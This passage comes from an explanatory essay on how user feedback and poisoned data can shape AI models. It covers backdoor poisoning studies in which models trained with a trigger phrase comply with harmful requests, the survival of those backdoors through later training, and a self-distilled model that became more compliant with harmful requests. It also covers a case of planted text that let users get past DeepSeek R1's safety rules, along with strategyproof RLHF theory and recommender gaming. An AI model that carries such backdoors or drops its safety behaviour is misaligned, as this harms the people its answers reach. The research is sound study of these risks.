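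They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the stage where user feedback comes in. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they used 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

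Banerjee and Aarne think the pretraining result suggests that a small number of samples can poison a model of any size, although the evidence covers only models with up to 13 billion weights. They also describe a case involving a released model. In 2025, a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. By their account, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on this text, and users could then get around its safety rules. Pliny was one person with no special access, although he published text rather than rating answers.

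These results apply only partly to ratings, because an attacker who plants documents writes every word of them, while a user must first get the model to produce the words. Hillel and colleagues' comparison, 97% against 51% or 65%, gives some idea of how much this weakens the attack.

The trigger makes a bigger difference. Nobody else's writing contains the secret phrase, so there are almost no competing examples, however large the collection grows. This is the best possible case for the attacker. The hotel owner can't use a trigger, because travellers wouldn't know to type it. She has to change the answer to an ordinary question, where the model has existing knowledge and other people may have voted. The near-constant number is therefore more relevant to obscure subjects than to popular ones.

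A model goes through a lot more training after pretraining, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive it. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The behavior gradually weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

Users can also influence answers without changing the model's weights. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes how people's posts can mislead an AI research tool that retrieves them while preparing an answer.

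### Whether later training removes the poison

Companies retrain their chatbots repeatedly, so a planted habit must also survive later training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed backdoors through two stages of training. They first fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests, but changed some of the examples so that a certain phrase would make the models comply. Poisoning 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples, about 90, was enough to make the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that included the phrase.

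Preference tuning with clean data then reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero, both with DPO and with a reward model. The second stage therefore hid what the attacker had done in the first, even though none of its data dealt with the trigger. This result is better for developers than one would expect from the overlap argument, probably because the second stage taught the models to avoid harmful answers in general.

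However, some of the habit remained. With 0.5% of the refusal examples poisoned, adding 1% of poisoned preference data brought the success rate close to 100%. Neither dose worked as well alone. In the smallest model, poisoned DPO data had to reach 2% to have the full effect alone, and poisoned reward-model data did almost nothing alone even at 5%. Sanderson and colleagues call this the single-attacker illusion, because each attack looks harmless when tested separately.

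This suggests that a company's choice of training method affects how much users' votes can change a model, and that a reward model may offer some protection. Someone who votes in every round might also be able to build on weak effects left by earlier rounds. But Sanderson and colleagues let their attacker edit the training data directly, so they didn't test either idea with ordinary votes. Most earlier research on poisoned human feedback also assumes that the attacker can edit the data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) likewise lets the attacker alter a fixed set of preferences.

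### Newer ways of learning from users

Kleine Buening and colleagues train a model on users' follow-up messages. They warn that this method can't by itself distinguish well-meant messages from hostile ones, and they don't measure how much damage a hostile user could do.

A study without any attacker gives some idea of how far the effects of this kind of feedback can spread. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) used a similar method to train Qwen3 14B, a model with 14 billion weights, with only 20 prompts. All were harmful requests that the model at first refused or answered safely. A second model played a friendly user who accepted the refusals and praised them.

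After repeated rounds, the trained model became less safe. On a separate set of 440 harmful requests, its compliance rate rose from 31% to as much as 55% when the simulated user commented on each answer, and reached 64% when the user instead gave general advice before the answer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found that mixing in random harmless prompts didn't prevent this kind of decline.

These results support the claim that feedback from a few narrow conversations can change how a model behaves in others. The simulated user praised refusals but the model learned to refuse less, which suggests that the change can be hard to predict and that an attacker could easily get a result they didn't want. The results don't show that a few users could do this to a commercial chatbot, because the model was trained on almost nothing except the 20 prompts.

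Some newer systems learn from feedback without changing their weights. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) tests one that writes rules for itself in plain text and keeps those that improve its results. Poisoned feedback repeatedly led the system to write the attacker's rule, but it never kept that rule when it checked new rules against clean examples. It did keep the rule in the runs where the attacker had also poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of those examples.

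A chatbot company could face a similar problem if it judged new models by ratings from the same users whose feedback trained them. A user who helped plant an answer could then vote for it again during the test.

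## When it pays to give false feedback

Suppose five users say how warm a chatbot's tone should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Four of them want a 4 and the fifth wants a 6. If the developer trains the model towards the mean of their answers and everyone is honest, the result is 4.4. The fifth user can get a result closer to the 6 he wants by claiming to want a 10, which raises the mean to 5.2.

The other four can do the same. If each of them reports 2.5 instead of 4, the mean falls to 4, and the fifth user can't push it back up because the scale ends at 10. He is worse off than if everybody had been honest, and none of the five ratings the developer receives matches what anyone wants.

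Using the median, the middle answer when all the answers are in order, removes the incentive to misreport. The median is 4 whether the fifth user answers honestly or claims a 10. Someone above the median can move it only by reporting a number below it, which moves it further from what they want. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) traces this result to the economist Hervé Moulin. It holds when each person has one favourite point on the scale and likes a result less the further it is from that point. Under the same condition, no group can misreport in a way that benefits all its members. The drawback is that the median doesn't depend on how much people care. If the fifth user cared enormously about warmth and the others hardly at all, the result would still be 4.

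### Lone users and groups

If a million users give ratings, one who exaggerates by four points moves the mean by 0.000004 points. If he would pay $10 for one extra point of warmth, the false rating is worth $0.00004 to him, which is too little to justify spending even a few seconds on it.

If 100,000 people each exaggerate by four points, the mean moves by 0.4, which at the same price is worth $4 to every user who wants more warmth. But a member of the group who doesn't take part still gets almost all of that, since her own exaggeration would add only 0.000004. She is better off free riding, that is, letting the others exaggerate, and if they all reason this way, nobody exaggerates. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), a paper on groups that try to influence algorithms, traces the classic account of this problem to Olson's work on collective action.

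A group that overcomes free riding still has to get its members to do the same thing. *Sync or Sink* (Karan and Vincent, 2025) found that when members carried out a plan inconsistently, the group's success rate fell from 100% to just under 60% in some experiments. The group may also have opponents, and another 100,000 people who exaggerate by four points in the other direction would cancel the effect.

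These figures are based on the assumption that everyone rates the same thing, so they understate how much influence one person can have on rarely rated questions such as the hotel owner's.

### Strategyproof training

Real feedback covers many qualities at once, and people usually compare answers instead of entering numbers. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask whether a developer can still remove the incentive to lie. (This is a different paper from the 2026 one on follow-up messages.) They consider k labellers who compare pairs of answers for training and disagree about how the model should behave.

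A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can ever gain by misreporting. If Jᵢ is how much labeller i likes the way the trained model behaves, the method has to satisfy

Jᵢ(model trained on i's honest feedback) ≥ Jᵢ(model trained on i's false feedback)

for every labeller and every possible lie, whatever feedback the others give.

Users can also exaggerate their preferences when they compare answers. A person who prefers one answer by one point picks it about 73% of the time, while a person who prefers it by three points picks it about 95% of the time. So someone with a mild preference can imitate a strong one by always picking the answer they prefer.

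Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods designed for people who disagree aren't strategyproof. Their example for the first method has two labellers, User 1 and User 2, and two ways of answering. It describes the qualities of an answer with abstract numbers, but these qualities could be humour and detail. User 1 cares only about humour and User 2 only about detail.

| | Style A | Style B |
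|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Detail | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total satisfaction if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Apparent total if User 1 claims to dislike detail | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If all users give honest feedback, a developer who maximises total satisfaction picks Style A, and User 1 gets a satisfaction of 0.5. If User 1 claims to dislike detail as much as he likes humour, Style A appears worthless to him, so the developer picks Style B and User 1 gets 0.75. The second method, MaxMin-RLHF, is meant to protect whichever user is worst off. A similar lie also works against it, because User 1 then appears to be the user who would be worst off under Style A.

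One liar can do much more harm than this. Suppose nine users each get one point of satisfaction from plain answers. A tenth user wants formal answers and gets nothing from plain ones. The only alternative is a style full of emoji. Nobody cares about the emoji either way, but this style is very slightly more formal, which is worth 0.01 points to the tenth user. Exaggerating his love of formality wouldn't help much, because the emoji style has so little of it, so he claims that the emoji are worth ten points to him. The developer sees ten points against nine and switches to emoji. Total satisfaction falls from 9 points to the 0.01 that the liar gains.

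The other nine users can't stop him by reporting honestly, because they are indifferent to emoji. This example simplifies a proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues that a single strategic labeller can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad. The result is a worst case, and it requires a method that lets one person claim a preference stronger than everyone else's combined.

### Why safety has a price

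A developer could insist on a strategyproof method, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, such a method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best attainable welfare, meaning the labellers' average satisfaction. With a million labellers, that is a millionth. Collecting more comparisons from each labeller doesn't raise this limit.

The proof relies on a theorem about elections that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. Suppose nine voters choose among three candidates, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Four voters want Ann, three want Bob and two want Cat, so Ann wins. But if Cat's two supporters prefer Bob to Ann, they can do better by voting for Bob, who then wins five to four.

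Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that when at least three candidates can win and voters may rank them in any order, the only voting rule under which nobody ever gains by lying is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins. With only two candidates, nobody gains by lying in an ordinary majority vote.

Kleine Buening and colleagues treat training as an election in which the model's possible behaviours are the candidates and the labellers are the voters. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by giving false feedback. Such a method would give a strategyproof voting rule, so it would have to obey a single labeller or limit itself to two fixed behaviours.

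Suppose there are five labellers and the method always picks the first one's favourite behaviour. That behaviour is worth 1 to him and almost nothing to the other four. His second choice is worth 0.99 to him and 1 to each of the others. The method produces a total value of about 1, roughly a fifth of the 4.99 his second choice would have produced. A method that only ever chooses between two behaviours fails in another way, because in some cases every labeller will find both worthless.

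Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose each of the five has a favourite that nobody else likes, and all five have the same close second choice. The lottery winner picks his own favourite, so total satisfaction is about 1, and the second choice that would have satisfied everyone never wins.

These cases are extreme, and people's wishes for a chatbot probably overlap a lot more. The theorem also assumes that people can have any preferences. It doesn't apply to the median of the warmth ratings, because preferences on a single scale are more limited. Someone who wants a 6, and likes a result less the further it is from 6, can't prefer a 2 to a 5.

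### A method based on medians

Kleine Buening and colleagues use this escape to design a method of their own, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the value that best explains the choices a person made. The method works in four steps:

1. It estimates from each labeller's comparisons how much that person values each quality, such as humour or detail.
2. Because people choose inconsistently, it also works out a range of plausible values around each estimate.
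3. It takes the median across labellers for each quality separately. Since the estimates are ranges, each median is a range too.
4. It picks the model that does best if the true medians are the least favourable ones in those ranges. This is the pessimistic part.

The method needs two strong assumptions. A labeller's satisfaction has to be a weighted sum of known qualities, and the developer has to be able to adjust each quality independently. Under the second assumption, the best model has as much as possible of each quality whose median weight among labellers is positive, and as little as possible of each quality whose median weight is negative. This amounts to a majority vote on whether the model should have more or less of each quality, and with only two options, a labeller gains nothing by voting falsely.

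In the humour example, User 1 could lie about detail to get more humour because the two qualities were linked. Qualities of real answers are often linked too. More detail usually means more length, and a developer may not be able to provide one without the other.

Even with these assumptions, the method is only approximately strategyproof. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most a labeller can gain by lying is about

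κ · √(d/n)

where d is the number of qualities, n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes, and κ measures how well those comparisons cover the ways the model could behave. Four times as many comparisons would halve this limit. Some incentive remains because the estimates contain errors. If a labeller only slightly likes humour, the method might conclude that she slightly dislikes it, and she can guard against that by exaggerating.

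The model's shortfall from the best attainable welfare is at most about √(d/k) + k · √(d/n), again without constants and assuming good coverage. The first part shrinks as more labellers join, but the second part grows unless each labeller also makes many more comparisons. With 100 labellers and ten qualities, the second part falls to 1 once each labeller has made 100,000 comparisons. With a million users, each would have to make ten trillion. These are upper limits, and the method might do far better in practice. The guarantee seems better suited to a small panel of labellers who each make many comparisons than to chatbot users who occasionally click a thumbs-up.

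### The voting rule inside ordinary training

Companies that use ordinary preference tuning apply a voting rule without choosing one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a standard reward model trained on many people's comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the probability that people prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs.

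Election theorists have long known that people can manipulate a Borda count by misreporting their preferences. Suppose five people rank three answers, and an answer earns two points for each first place and one for each second place. Three people rank them A, B, C and the other two rank them B, A, C. Answer A wins with 8 points to B's 7. If the two who prefer B falsely rank A last, A drops to 6 points and B wins.

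B wins even though three of the five people like A best. This can also happen under a Borda count when nobody lies. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists it as a known weakness that an option can beat every other one head to head and still lose. If the three who like A retaliate by falsely ranking B last, A wins again, but C comes second even though all five people like it least.

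The equivalent trick for someone who rates a chatbot's answers is to mark down the best rival to the answer they prefer. The hotel owner could give a thumbs-down to every answer that recommends the good hotel across the road.

People with better reasons than hers can have the same incentive. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer students. Training on honest votes teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users a little and hurts the poorer ones badly. This can happen because a comparison records which answer a student prefers but not how much it matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover people's average satisfaction from such comparisons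 alone. A poorer student who voted dishonestly to keep the grant in the answers might well make the chatbot better overall.

More recently, however, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) showed in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that ordinary training is strategyproof under certain conditions. The trained model then affects people's welfare as if it answered each question by picking a labeller at random and giving the answer that person chose. If 60% of labellers prefer one of two answers, that answer in effect comes up 60% of the time. Anyone who votes against their real preference only makes the answer they dislike more common.

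This doesn't contradict the other results. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues examined respond to how strongly people seem to care, whereas this theory counts only the direction of each vote. The Borda count trick needs at least three answers, but here the model chooses between two at a time.

The conditions are demanding, though. Satisfaction again has to be a weighted sum of fixed qualities. The questions in the training data have to match those people ask after release. Labellers also have to pick the answer they prefer every time, since otherwise someone with a mild preference could gain by hiding her hesitation.

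Letting a random labeller decide also has a drawback. A majority with a weak preference can override a small group with a very strong one, as with the Pell Grant. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss has no upper limit in the worst case. The loss was modest in the four sets of real choices they examined, including one from 2,387 people comparing chatbot answers.

### Giving accurate people more weight

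Some feedback has a right answer, and a developer can then check who tends to be right. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose giving such people more influence over time. Each labeller states the probability that one answer is better than another, and the developer takes a weighted average of these reports. After the outcome is known, the developer updates each labeller's weight:

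new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average of (report − outcome)²)

The outcome is 1 if the first answer turned out better and 0 if it didn't, and α determines how severe the penalty is. Suppose a labeller thinks the first answer has a 70% chance of being better. If she reports 0.7, her expected squared error is 0.21. If she reports 1, it rises to 0.3, so she can expect to lose more weight. A labeller who wants as much weight as possible should therefore report what she believes.

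Hao and Duan compare the developer's total error with that of the most accurate labeller. Under a simple average, the gap can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Under their method, it grows only with the square root of that number, so the average gap per round shrinks towards zero. They checked this in simulations with randomly generated preferences, not with people who had a reason to lie.

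The method depends on labellers wanting weight for its own sake, but Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real people care more about how the finished model behaves. A patient manipulator could build up her weight by rating honestly on other subjects, then use it for the one false rating she cares about. Even taking the median no longer makes honesty the best strategy in the 2024 version of the theory, because each labeller wants the developer to pick her own report and so tries to guess where the middle will be.

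The developer also needs to find out what the right answer was. In their 2026 paper, Hao and Duan apply the method to traffic reports, which a navigation company can later check against nearly 40,000 sensors in California's roads. They acknowledge that ordinary online labelling has no such check. A developer has no comparable way to measure which hotel is best or how warm a chatbot should be.

### How well the theory fits chatbots

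Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer gives each labeller a fixed set of comparisons. Their guarantee depends on this, because it stops labellers from changing how well the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour. But chatbot users write their own prompts, so they can put all their votes on one obscure question. The training data then no longer matches what other people ask, although the result of Wojtowicz and colleagues requires it to.

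The theory also gives each person a fixed influence, but a user who rates more answers may have more influence over the training. A user can defeat even the median by opening several accounts. In the warmth example, the fifth user could open four more accounts and ask for a 6 from all five. The median of the nine ratings would then be 6, which is his real preference, and he would have stated it truthfully each time. Most earlier research on incentives avoids this problem by assuming contracted professionals, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out, while ordinary users are unvetted. To take a median over people, the company must also know which ratings came from the same person, which is harder when it separates feedback from identities, as Anthropic does.

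A more basic problem is that, in these theories, feedback counts as honest if it matches how the labeller wants the model to behave. The hotel owner's thumbs-up misstates which hotel is best, but it accurately states what she wants the model to tell travellers, so it would count as honest under a strategyproof method. Such a method removes people's reasons for disguising their wishes, but it can't detect whether those wishes are selfish.

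Other differences make gaming less attractive than the theory suggests. A liar has to know roughly what everyone else wants. The fifth user gained by asking for a 10 because the others wanted less warmth than he did. If they had all wanted an 8, asking for a 10 would have moved the mean further from his 6. Chatbot users can't see each other's ratings and don't know how the company combines them.

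Users often don't know whether the company uses their feedback. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to send feedback about those features. The others often gave users no reason to send feedback, or only a vague one, such as that it would help improve the model. Working with eBay, the researchers also interviewed 13 of its users about a prototype feedback tool. Some immediately understood that feedback could help train a model, but others doubted that anyone would read it. Participants also disagreed about whether they were rating a single answer or the whole feature. Thirteen users of one shopping site can't represent all chatbot users, but this uncertainty is probably common. A user who thinks her vote has a one in a hundred chance of counting should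 value it at a hundredth of what it would achieve if it did count.

### Who has enough to gain

Giving false feedback isn't worth the effort for most people, except those who keep most of the benefit themselves or who enjoy taking part whatever the result.

Sellers are the clearest case. Suppose the hotel owner needs two days to rate 200 answers and values that time at $400, while a place at the top of the chatbot's list would bring her $10,000 in extra profit. The effort pays if it has more than a 4% chance of working. These figures are invented, but they show that a small chance of success can be enough when one person collects the whole gain, so free riding isn't a problem. People do misreport for personal gain. Hao and Duan cite research in which many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, gave false answers to screening questions, for example about their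 experience, to get better-paid work.

A political campaign faces the full free-rider problem, because all its supporters would share the benefit. It would also need a great many ratings, because it cares about popular subjects. But campaigns already know how to get people to do things that individually hardly affect the outcome, such as voting. They can appeal to loyalty, make rating answers part of an evening with other volunteers, or pay a few staff to run many accounts. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention that labellers might misreport to reinforce narratives that favour their own views. A campaign might settle for a small change in the answers, since they reach millions of people.

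Pranksters enjoy taking part, so they can't get the same reward by free-riding on others' efforts. Almost any embarrassing answer from the model will satisfy them. Better voting rules offer little protection against them, because a prankster who wants the model to talk nonsense doesn't need to hide that preference.

Users have the strongest reason to try to shape a system through their feedback when it adapts to them personally, because nobody else's ratings dilute theirs. Many already do this on Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented or real-life characters. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) counts 1,441 posts, 6.44% of those studied, about training a bot to play its character properly. Users wrote sample dialogue for the bot, edited its replies and believed it would pick up their writing style. Most of this probably changes the text the bot is given,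 not the shared model's weights.

But these users have much less reason to lie. Someone who wants a warmth of 6 from a chatbot that learns only from him should ask for a 6, because if he asks for a 10 he may get it. He might still exaggerate if the system learned slowly, or mark down a good answer to keep the system from learning the wrong thing from it. Even sincere training can overshoot. One Character.AI user found that quotes from a real person had made the bot "kind of a menace at times".

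## How people behave when a recommender learns from them

TikTok, Spotify and Netflix use recommenders, which choose the next video, song or film based on what a person has clicked on, watched or liked, and on what people with similar habits have enjoyed. Most chatbot users never see what their feedback does, but recommender users can often see their clicks change what they get. Recommenders are therefore a good place to study whether people act differently when they know a system is learning from them. An experiment and several surveys suggest that many do.

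### What a like tells the platform

Most recommenders rely on the assumption that people's reactions depend only on the item in front of them. If someone enjoys a song, they should be equally likely to click the like button whichever algorithm picked it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption against a rival model, in which people also think about what the platform will learn from their reactions.

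The model compares two kinds of user. Let Z be the recommended item, B what the user does with it, and U(Z, B) how much the user enjoys the result. A naive user picks whatever gives the most enjoyment now:

choose B to maximise U(Z, B)

A strategic user looks ahead over all T recommendations and tries to maximise the expected total:

U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

Strategic and naive users behave differently because later recommendations depend on how the user reacted to earlier ones. With only one recommendation, the strategic user has nothing to plan for and behaves like the naive one.

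Cen and colleagues give the example of an Instagram user who comes across a cat video he would enjoy, but thinks that if he watches it, the app will then show him only cat videos. Suppose this video is worth 1 point of enjoyment to him, later cat videos are worth 0.5 each because he gets bored, and the usual mixture is worth 0.8 per video. If he plans to watch ten more videos, watching this one gives him 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 points, while skipping it gives him 10 × 0.8 = 8. He therefore skips it, which looks the same to the platform as disliking it. If he only has time for two more videos, watching gives him 2 points and skipping gives him 1.6, so he watches it.

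A user who doesn't want more videos like the one he is watching acts on how he thinks the app works, even if he is wrong. If he believes it counts only likes and comments, he can watch the whole video without liking it or commenting, but if he believes it measures viewing time, he has to stop early.

This kind of planning can be good for the platform too. In a simplified example from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), a user gains a point for clicking a video she likes and loses one for clicking a video she dislikes. She does better in the long run if she ignores a few comedies that she likes but that differ from her other favourites, and the platform's payoff also rises.

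The drawback is that her clicks show what she wanted one particular algorithm to infer about her tastes, not exactly what she likes. Cen and colleagues warn that this can mislead a platform about how she would behave under a different algorithm. It also makes recommenders harder to compare. If a new recommender gets more likes than the old one, people may be enjoying its choices more, or they may be clicking more often to correct it.

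### The music player experiment

To test whether people plan ahead, Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people online and gave them a music player built for the study. They excluded 93 for technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results, leaving 657.

Each participant listened to music in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart any song. The music player chose songs at random from 196 hits in 16 genres. Participants' clicks didn't affect which songs it chose, so the researchers could change what people believed about the algorithm without changing how songs were selected.

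The researchers varied two of the participants' beliefs. At the start, they told some participants that the study was a test of a music discovery algorithm, which would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the others that the study was about what music the general population likes, and didn't promise them any recommendations.

In the first session, the researchers told everyone to use the player as they would use Spotify or a similar service. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another group that it would give more weight to how long people listened to each song. They told a third group nothing about the algorithm.

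The group that heard about likes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 in the group that heard about listening time. That is about 1.8 times as many, though the paper's abstract gives 1.9. The table shows the average effect of each belief.

| What participants believed | Compared with | Likes and dislikes | Skips in the first five seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
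| Likes and dislikes count more | No information | +2.9 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Listening time counts more | No information | −3.0 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Personal recommendations will follow | No recommendations | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |

Participants who expected recommendations also spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think they were giving up some listening pleasure to get through more songs and teach the algorithm more. The promise of recommendations led people who used music services more than once a week to rate 4.7 more songs, compared with 1.5 more for less frequent users. This makes sense if people put in more effort when they care more about the result.

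There is less evidence that people used listening time strategically. Participants who thought it counted could have played their favourites for longer and cut other songs short, which would have made their listening times more varied. They did vary more, but the change wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

Participants in an experiment sometimes do what they think the researchers want. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain their results. The promise of recommendations didn't reveal how the algorithm worked, and each participant heard only one version of the study's purpose, so they had little basis for guessing what the researchers hoped to see. They still changed their behaviour, including their use of clicks that the instructions never mentioned. The group that heard about listening time also used likes and dislikes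 less, although nobody had told them to. This last result is a little less convincing as evidence, because people who are concentrating on how long they listen may forget about the buttons.

Cen and colleagues also point to a difference between age groups. When participants expected recommendations, those under 35 mainly skipped more songs, while older ones mainly rated more. A wish to please should have affected both groups in the same way. However, only the difference in skipping was statistically significant.

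Even if people were acting strategically, they weren't necessarily lying. Someone who clicks the like button more often because it affects their recommendations may be expressing their real taste more clearly. The experiment can't distinguish this from false feedback, because the researchers didn't know which songs people enjoyed. But some participants later admitted to giving false ratings. One hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm".

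The laboratory experiment has other limits. Real platforms rarely tell people which signals count, so users have to work this out from experience and may get it wrong. The experiment measured averages, which don't show how many people acted strategically. It also couldn't show whether acting strategically would have brought them better music. Cen and colleagues are unsure whether the findings apply where more is at stake, such as in news or job markets.

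### What people say about their own feeds

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to the algorithms they used in daily life, or to hide things from them. They classified 47% of the answers as clearly strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear.

The 47% is a rough estimate. The researchers had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it classified as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions. The question included examples of strategic behaviour, such as liking a song just to get similar ones, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

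The written answers give a better idea of what people do. Some look things up in private browsing mode to keep them out of their recommendations. One person has many YouTube accounts, so that watching a video sent by a friend won't affect the main one. Another leaves a playlist running for a day or two to get more of that genre. Several avoid liking songs they enjoy, because they don't want a feed full of similar ones.

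Nearly 60% of the TikTok users surveyed in *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) said they deliberately shape their feeds. One pressed "like" on animal videos and comedy they didn't enjoy, to get away from darker content.

*How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 40 people, recruited through Reddit, about how they think recommenders work. The participants had developed fairly sophisticated theories and changed their behaviour to get the recommendations they wanted. One had looked back through old Facebook posts to find out why the site seemed to have classed them as depressed. The participants averaged almost five hours a day using recommenders, so they probably know more about them than most people do.

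The behavior described so far concerns people's own feeds. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, asked 100 users of recommendation platforms whether they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people would see. Of these, 32 said they had. This is closer to what the hotel owner does.

In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz of Google expect the people and companies that supply content to be more strategic than the people who consume it. That seems likely, since suppliers often have income at stake. The surveys don't contradict this, because they show only that shaping a feed is fairly common among people who answer online questionnaires.

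### How one user's strategy affects others

A person who shapes only her own feed can still make the system worse for people like her. Haupt and colleagues demonstrate this with a model of a platform that first shows new users a random selection of videos, then bases all later recommendations on what they watched.

One example has majority videos, minority videos and mainstream videos that both groups enjoy. Suppose a minority user likes 90% of mainstream videos and 90% of minority ones, and her later recommendations matter twice as much to her as the trial period. If she watches everything she likes, she gets 0.6 points from the trial. But there is a 19% chance that the platform records her watching mainstream videos and no minority ones, and classifies her as a majority user. It will then recommend only videos she dislikes. Her expected total is about 2.05 points.

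If she skips every mainstream video, she gets only 0.3 points from the trial, but the platform always recognises her as a minority user. This raises her total to 2.1, so she hides a taste she shares with most people.

The platform treats mainstream viewing as a sign of the majority partly because other minority users avoid it. So each minority user who hides her mainstream taste makes it riskier for others to show theirs. Haupt and colleagues prove that, when there are two types of user, nobody in a group would be worse off if the others in that group stopped distorting their behaviour. In the example, the minority user would get 2.4 points from a platform that recommended mainstream videos to everyone, because she would have no reason to skip anything.

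Haupt and colleagues also conclude that minority users will watch minority videos they don't like, and so appear more stereotypical than they are. Some survey respondents described doing this. But this doesn't seem to help them in the example, because a user who skips all mainstream and majority videos is already certain to be recognised, so watching videos she dislikes only reduces her enjoyment.

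They suggest that platforms could assume minorities are larger than they appear in the data, choose more informative videos for the trial, or promise not to learn from mainstream viewing. They also think that likes and follows are easier to interpret than viewing, because people can click a button without giving up anything they enjoy. The music experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since the Blink-182 example shows that people can click a button dishonestly just as easily.

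### Groups that act together

Some people organise to change what a platform learns. Fedorova and colleagues describe movements on TikTok in which readers deliberately interact with books by marginalised authors because they believe the algorithm suppresses those books. Delivery drivers have coordinated to raise their pay, including through the #DeclineNow campaign on DoorDash. Other social media users share screenshots of harmful posts so that the platform doesn't count their attention as interest in the originals.

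Music fans also coordinate to promote their favourite artists. Karan and Vincent cite research on how these online campaigns work and what motivates people to organise them. Organisers have to teach members how to use the platform to help the campaign, and their instructions have to work on different kinds of devices.

Hardt and colleagues worked out how large such a group needs to be. Their theory is about classifiers, which are programs that label things, for example by tagging a freelancer's résumé with the skills it demonstrates. Group members all add the same signal to their data, such as an unusual character in a résumé, and pair it with the label they want. They succeed if the classifier later gives that label to anyone who uses the signal.

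For a classifier that fits its data perfectly, the chance of success S is at least

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) · ξ · Δ

Here α is the group's share of all users, and ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. Δ measures how strongly the ordinary data favours a different label, up to a maximum of 1.

The formula compares the group's examples, which all contain the signal, with everyone else's examples that happen to contain it. The group's make up a share α of all examples, and the others make up a share (1 − α) · ξ. If the group's examples greatly outnumber the others, the classifier learns the group's label.

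Suppose 1% of users take part and Δ is 1. If one ordinary example in 1,000 already contains the signal, the group's chance of success is at least 90%. If one in 100 contains it, the formula's lower bound is only 1%. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on how rare a signal the group chooses.

When nobody else uses the signal, the formula guarantees success to a group of any size, even one person. This is unrealistic because the theory assumes the company knows exactly how common every pattern is, while a real model has to see enough examples to learn the pattern.

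Hardt and colleagues tested how many examples that takes, using almost 30,000 résumés from a website for freelancers. They trained a language model more than 2,000 times to recognise ten computing skills. Fewer than 100 altered résumés were enough for near-perfect success when the group could change both the text and the labels, but it needed a few hundred when it could change only the text. The position of the signal hardly mattered, as long as no other résumé contained it.

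Small groups depend on their members following instructions. Karan and Vincent repeated the résumé test with some members using the wrong character or putting it in the wrong place. A group of 0.25% of users in which 10% made mistakes did better than a group of 0.5% in which 40% did. The larger group had more members who got it right (0.3% of all users, compared with 0.225%), so the mistakes must have hurt the group's results and not just wasted those members' effort.

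Groups usually can't use a secret signal with a recommender, so they promote a particular item instead. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner simulated fans who rearranged their playlists to promote songs on services such as Spotify. Fedorova and colleagues studied a similar strategy, in which users with popular tastes pretend to like something niche.

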